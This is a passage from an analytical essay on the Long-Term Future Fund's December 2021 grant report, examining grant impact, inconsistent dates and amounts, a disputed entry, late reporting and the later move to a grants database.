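A small grant can be worth making even if it probably didn't change the recipient's career. If there was only a 5% chance that Ho entered the field because of his $4,800 grant, the fund was paying the equivalent of $96,000 for a researcher who has now worked on AI for years. Zilgalvis's $250,000 is harder to defend. Both of the alternatives he described could still have led to a degree, so the grant may mainly have saved him some years of work or a large debt. A graduate without debt is also freer to take a badly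 paid job in biosecurity, but these benefits are smaller than that of enabling someone to become a biologist who otherwise wouldn't have.

Hartree, whose independent study the managers had referred to a private donor, saw "a strong counterfactual case" that the grant had been important for his new projects. He also credited a friend, Peter McIntyre, who had encouraged him to apply. He thought McIntyre had brought forward his search for funding by at least several months, and might have been responsible for much of what followed. Both claims may be true, but a funder that took full credit for Hartree's projects would be taking some credit that belongs to McIntyre.

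A later Long-Term Future Fund report gives more useful detail about the outcome of a grant to a master's student. The student said the grant had let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs, and that he would graduate in March instead of June. He had also published several papers and won places at four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. Avoiding part-time work and graduating earlier give some idea of the grant's effect, but the papers and PhD places are weaker evidence because a strong student might have had them anyway.

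A better test would compare grantees with similar people who did not get the money. The LTFF was well placed to run one because it used a scoring threshold. Applicants just above and just below the threshold should have been much alike, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the grants. The eight grants here are far too few for this, but Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants paid between January 2022 and April 2023, when the fund rejected about half of the applications it evaluated. Even with a larger sample, some rejected applicants would have found money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less effective than they were. The analysis of 647 fellowship alumni that included PIBBSS cannot replace this comparison, because it followed only people who had won places.

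In the discussion under the report for 2022 and early 2023, the fund wrote that it was trying to have outside groups do most of its retrospective evaluations, partly to reduce bias. Outside evaluators would still need to know what each applicant had planned to do without the money, which people remember poorly after a few years of success. Of the study grants in the December report, only Zilgalvis's entry includes this information.

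## Do the report's amounts and dates hold up, and why did such reports end?

The public records of the late 2021 round disagree on when the fund paid its grants and how much it paid, which anyone evaluating the grants years later needs to know. One grantee appears with two amounts that differ by $132,057, and a search of the grants database for late 2021 would miss the round's largest grant.

### Dates

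In *December 2021*, published on the EA Funds website, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues give three different periods for the same grants. They first assign the grants to the fourth quarter of 2021, then write that the fund paid them between August and December, and a few lines later say between July and December. The page header has a single date, 31 December 2021, which is probably just a label for the web page. The header of the May 2021 report has 2 April 2021, although the Long-Term Future Fund had been making those grants since the previous November.

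EA Funds' grants database gives a funding date for each grant. The dates below come from an April 2026 copy of the database on the website Longterm Wiki; the copy appears to show each quarter by its first month. Fifteen of the December report's named grants are dated late 2021, including those for the Seldonian library, Dreksler, Reber and Hoeltgen. Six are dated early 2022: PIBBSS, DeChant, Shimi, Ho, William D'Alessandro's course on longtermism, and Nick Wilson's island study at the University of Otago. Together these six total $466,725, just over a quarter of the itemised money. The grant for Jeanmaire's PhD is dated early 2021.

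The early 2022 dates make sense if the database records when the fund paid each grant. The PIBBSS fellowship began in June 2022 and D'Alessandro's course was also for 2022, so the managers may have approved both grants in late 2021 and paid them a little later. In that case, Bergal and colleagues were wrong to write that the fund had paid everything by December. The fund's next report counts grants paid from January 2022, so it may have counted these six again.

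Jeanmaire's date is harder to explain. The May 2021 report lists all 27 grants the fund made from November 2020 to the spring of 2021. She is not named in it, and neither of the two anonymous grants is for a PhD in public policy. The database entry may be a mistake, or it may record an earlier step, such as her application.

Grants from the two previous reports also have dates that do not match their rounds, some too early and some too late.

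| Grant | Payout report | Date in the database copy |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner ($30,000) | May 2021 | Early 2020 |
| David Manheim ($80,000) | May 2021 | Late 2021 |
| Nick Hay, Aryeh Englander, Andrei Alexandru, Thomas Moynihan and Kai Sandbrink | July 2021 | Late 2021 |
| Caroline Jeanmaire ($121,672) | December 2021 | Early 2021 |
| PIBBSS and five others ($466,725) | December 2021 | Early 2022 |

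The database's late 2021 grants include at least six from earlier reports and leave out seven from the December round, so the payout reports are a better guide to which grants the managers considered together.

### Amounts

The 27 amounts in the May 2021 report add up to $1,650,795, the total the fund reported. Nobody outside the fund can check the December total this way, because the December report leaves out two grants.

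The 32 itemised grants total $1,775,102, which is $306,475 less than the stated total of $2,081,577. The two withheld grants would come to $306,475 if the stated total includes the $110,000 in grants that the managers referred to private donors. If it does not, the fund paid $1,665,102 of the itemised grants, and the withheld grants would come to $416,475. The fund left private referrals out of its total in May, which favours the higher figure. The count of 34 grantees favours the lower one, because the 32 itemised grants and two withheld ones make 34 only if Wentworth and Hartree, whose grants the managers referred, are counted.

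The header of the EA Funds page gives a total of $2,123,577, which is $42,000 more than the total in the text, but both give 34 grantees. The managers may have corrected the amount of a single grant. Someone may instead have removed one of the three withdrawn grants from the text and forgotten the header, but then the number of grantees would probably differ too.

The largest known discrepancy is in Dreksler's survey grant, which is $99,550.89 in Bergal's entry and $231,608 in the database. ARM Fund's *Grants* page, which lists AI grants that the same team had recommended for the LTFF, also has $231,608, though it probably draws on the same records as the database. Both Bergal's entry and the page describe two years of funding, so a longer grant does not seem to explain the difference. The fund may have increased the grant after Bergal wrote her entry, or she may have listed only a first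 instalment. Her amount is also the only one in the report with cents, which suggests that someone converted it from another currency and could have made an error.

If the higher figure is right, Dreksler received about $116,000 a year, and hers was the third largest AI grant of the round. AI work's share of the itemised money would rise from 68% to 70%. If the fund used the higher figure in its total, less would be left for the two withheld grants.

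| Total used | Amount for Dreksler | Left for withheld grants if the total includes private referrals | Left if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,081,577 | $99,551 | $306,475 | $416,475 |
| $2,081,577 | $231,608 | $174,418 | $284,418 |
| $2,123,577 | $99,551 | $348,475 | $458,475 |
| $2,123,577 | $231,608 | $216,418 | $326,418 |

Unless there are other errors, the two withheld grants therefore total between about $174,000 and $458,000, and donors don't know what this money was for. Even at the low end, the two grants average $87,000 each, which exceeds 25 of the 32 itemised grants.

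### The Center for Election Science's objection

Showing grantees their entries before publication did not always prevent mistakes. The day after the report by Bergal and colleagues appeared, Aaron Hamlin of the Center for Election Science objected in the discussion below it to Gleave's entry on the Center's $50,000 grant. Gleave had doubted that the Center could have much influence on federal elections. Hamlin replied that states could adopt approval voting by ballot initiative for both houses of Congress and for presidential elections. He also thought Gleave had made local reform look like the Center's only goal and had got its cost-effectiveness wrong. The Center had already sent the fund these corrections.

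Gleave answered about four hours later. He explained that the fund had accidentally published an old draft and had now replaced it. In the new version, he accepted that the Center might affect Congress by changing state rules, but he still doubted that it would affect presidential elections. When only two candidates have a real chance, approval voting and ordinary voting effectively produce the same winner. He expected presidential races to remain two-candidate contests until approval voting could decide a majority of electoral college votes.

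Gleave and Hamlin also disagreed about cost. Gleave had estimated that the Center's victories in Fargo and St Louis cost an average of $10 per voter. He understood the objection to be that this figure counted the Center's whole budget, much of which paid for longer-term work. He agreed that the figure was rough, but doubted that a careful calculation would look better, because the Center had presumably started in places where winning was unusually easy. Hamlin thought Gleave's reply dealt fairly with his concerns.

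Some small errors remained after the correction. Gleave's entry still places St Louis in "MI", which is Michigan, not Missouri. The line describing the grant's purpose still mentions only local campaigns. Habryka's entry on Manheim repeats some of its own text. These errors don't affect the case for a grant, but the report seems to have been prepared in a hurry.

### Why the report was late

The report came out seven and a half months after the end of 2021 and about a year after the earliest grants. A reader, Evan Gaensbauer, asked what had caused the delay. He had spoken to dozens of people who hesitated to apply because they had too little information to tell whether it was worth the effort, and he thought late reports made this worse. He suggested paying an assistant to take over the managers' basic tasks and was willing to encourage others to donate to fund this.

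Parikh agreed that the report was much later than he would have liked. Writing it took time that the managers could have spent evaluating applications. He had found it hard to recruit good enough managers, and existing ones often left for other projects. He didn't think assistants would help much, because the person who decided on a grant had to explain the decision.

He also argued that the fund had less need to be transparent because a large proportion of EA Funds' money came from Open Philanthropy. This makes some sense for Open Philanthropy, which employed the fund's chair and could easily ask about a grant, but it hardly applies to small donors, who mostly had to rely on what the fund published.

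Parikh remarked that the application form took less than an hour. An anonymous commenter replied that one successful applicant had probably spent more than 30 hours on it, asking several people for feedback and rewriting it from scratch at least once. This is only one case, but an applicant that careful would probably want to read why earlier applications succeeded.

The July 2021 report was also late. In it, Bergal and colleagues admitted that it was "substantially delayed" and hoped to publish the next one "very soon". They also shortened that next report, which Bergal explained by saying that the fund was making more grants and the managers had limited time. Ten of the 32 itemised grants, worth $209,499 in total, have a stated purpose but no reasons for funding them, and Jeanmaire's PhD accounts for more than half of that sum. The managers gave at least a brief explanation for the other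 22, which received 88% of the itemised money.

### Optional reports

EA Funds had also begun to let grantees keep their grants private. Bergal and a colleague announced the policy on 13 November 2021 in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021). Under the policy, declining a public report would very rarely affect the chances of an individual or a new organisation, though it might slightly reduce those of an established one. Bergal said that several people had avoided applying because of the reports. An applicant might worry about future employers, for example, or be asking for money for mental health support. She thought that funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

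Several donors disagreed. One commenter feared donations would disappear into "mysterious black holes". Devon Fritz did not think paying for someone's mental health support was the best way to improve the long-term future, and he would have no way of knowing whether the LTFF was funding it. He proposed that the fund publish how much it spent on each type of private grant without naming anyone. Bergal liked the idea and promised to discuss it.

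Parikh replied in April 2022 that EA Funds was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement, and that it referred private grants to private funders so that donors' money did not go to projects they could not see. The December round does not seem to have worked this way. Its only private referrals were the grants to Wentworth and Hartree, and the managers described both publicly. The fund therefore appears to have paid for the two withheld grants itself. Parikh had just taken over EA Funds and may have been describing a newer practice.

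On the day the December report appeared, Robert Jones pointed out that Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate, was recommending funds like these to "most people", who could not assess the managers for themselves. An outside organisation can do some of that assessment for them. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes how, from 2023, the organisation allocated one of its own funds on the advice of grantmakers it had assessed, including the LTFF. This gives donors some reason to trust the managers, but donors still cannot find out what a private grant was for.

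### A database in place of reasons

EA Funds launched its grants database on 18 October 2022, two months after the December 2021 report was published. In *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database*, Parikh, posting as calebp (2022), called the old reports excellent but said they took too much of the managers' time. The database lists the fund, grantee and amount for each public grant, with a short description. Parikh expected most entries to appear soon after payment and warned that some might be wrong because EA Funds was still testing the database. In February 2023 EA Funds added a file that anyone could download and analyse.

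This was faster than the reports and covered far more grants. EA Funds' *Grants Database* eventually listed 1,591 grants that its funds recommended between 2017 and 2025, but it left out the managers' reasons. In August 2022, Parikh had written that he was "less excited about just reporting our grant making" than about explaining it, because explanations could improve readers' judgement of projects. He hoped that managers would sometimes write about a few grants they were excited about, and thought that these write-ups and the database would together keep most of the value of the old reports.

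The May 2021 report contains a good example of what donors lost. Explaining a $41,869 grant to an anonymous PhD student, Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would lead to 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week, at a cost of roughly $50 to $200 an hour. For a typical junior AI safety researcher, he would be very keen to pay $50 an hour, slightly in favour at $100 and inclined to refuse at $200. A reader who expects only one extra hour a week can calculate a cost of nearly $400 an hour and conclude that the grant was a mistake.

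In the same report, Gleave explained why he was often reluctant to fund PhDs. Good candidates can usually get money from a university, a government or their adviser, so those who apply to the LTFF are disproportionately people other funders have turned down. He made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000, because Elders was not eligible for most of the other sources. A donor could see from the database that the fund had made a large payment for a PhD, but not that Gleave had considered this objection.

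Publishing the reasons for grants also let grantees correct them. Hamlin could challenge Gleave's view of federal elections only because Gleave had written it down. Donors were also paying mostly for the managers' judgement. When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in 2026, it said it would not pass its name to a new team because its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

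The LTFF still published some payout reports after 2022, one covering January 2022 to April 2023 and another covering May 2023 to March 2024. But when Bergal stepped down as chair in 2023, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had "fairly little insight" into how the fund operated at the time.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

New grants continued to appear in the database in 2025. The Animal Welfare Fund, which EA Funds also runs, was still publishing payout reports, and its report for July to December 2025 covers 21 grants worth $2.48 million. That fund has a full-time head, which supports Parikh's view that part-time managers had too little time to write. It also has far fewer grants to explain than the LTFF had.

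When the LTFF closed in August 2026, EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff. The new fund will keep using the database and plans to publish quarterly reports that give totals by subject and explain a representative selection of grants. It promised the first report before the end of 2026. Private grants will not appear in the database, but the fund will include them in the totals, much as Fritz had suggested almost five years earlier.

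The LTFF's managers planned to distribute up to three quarters of its remaining balance themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding programme that Habryka had recently started. The other quarter was to help start the Transformative AI Fund, which reported a seed grant of about $1 million. If that grant was the LTFF's contribution, the managers could distribute as much as $3 million. Lightcone Commons is separate from EA Funds, so donors may not find grants made through it in the database.
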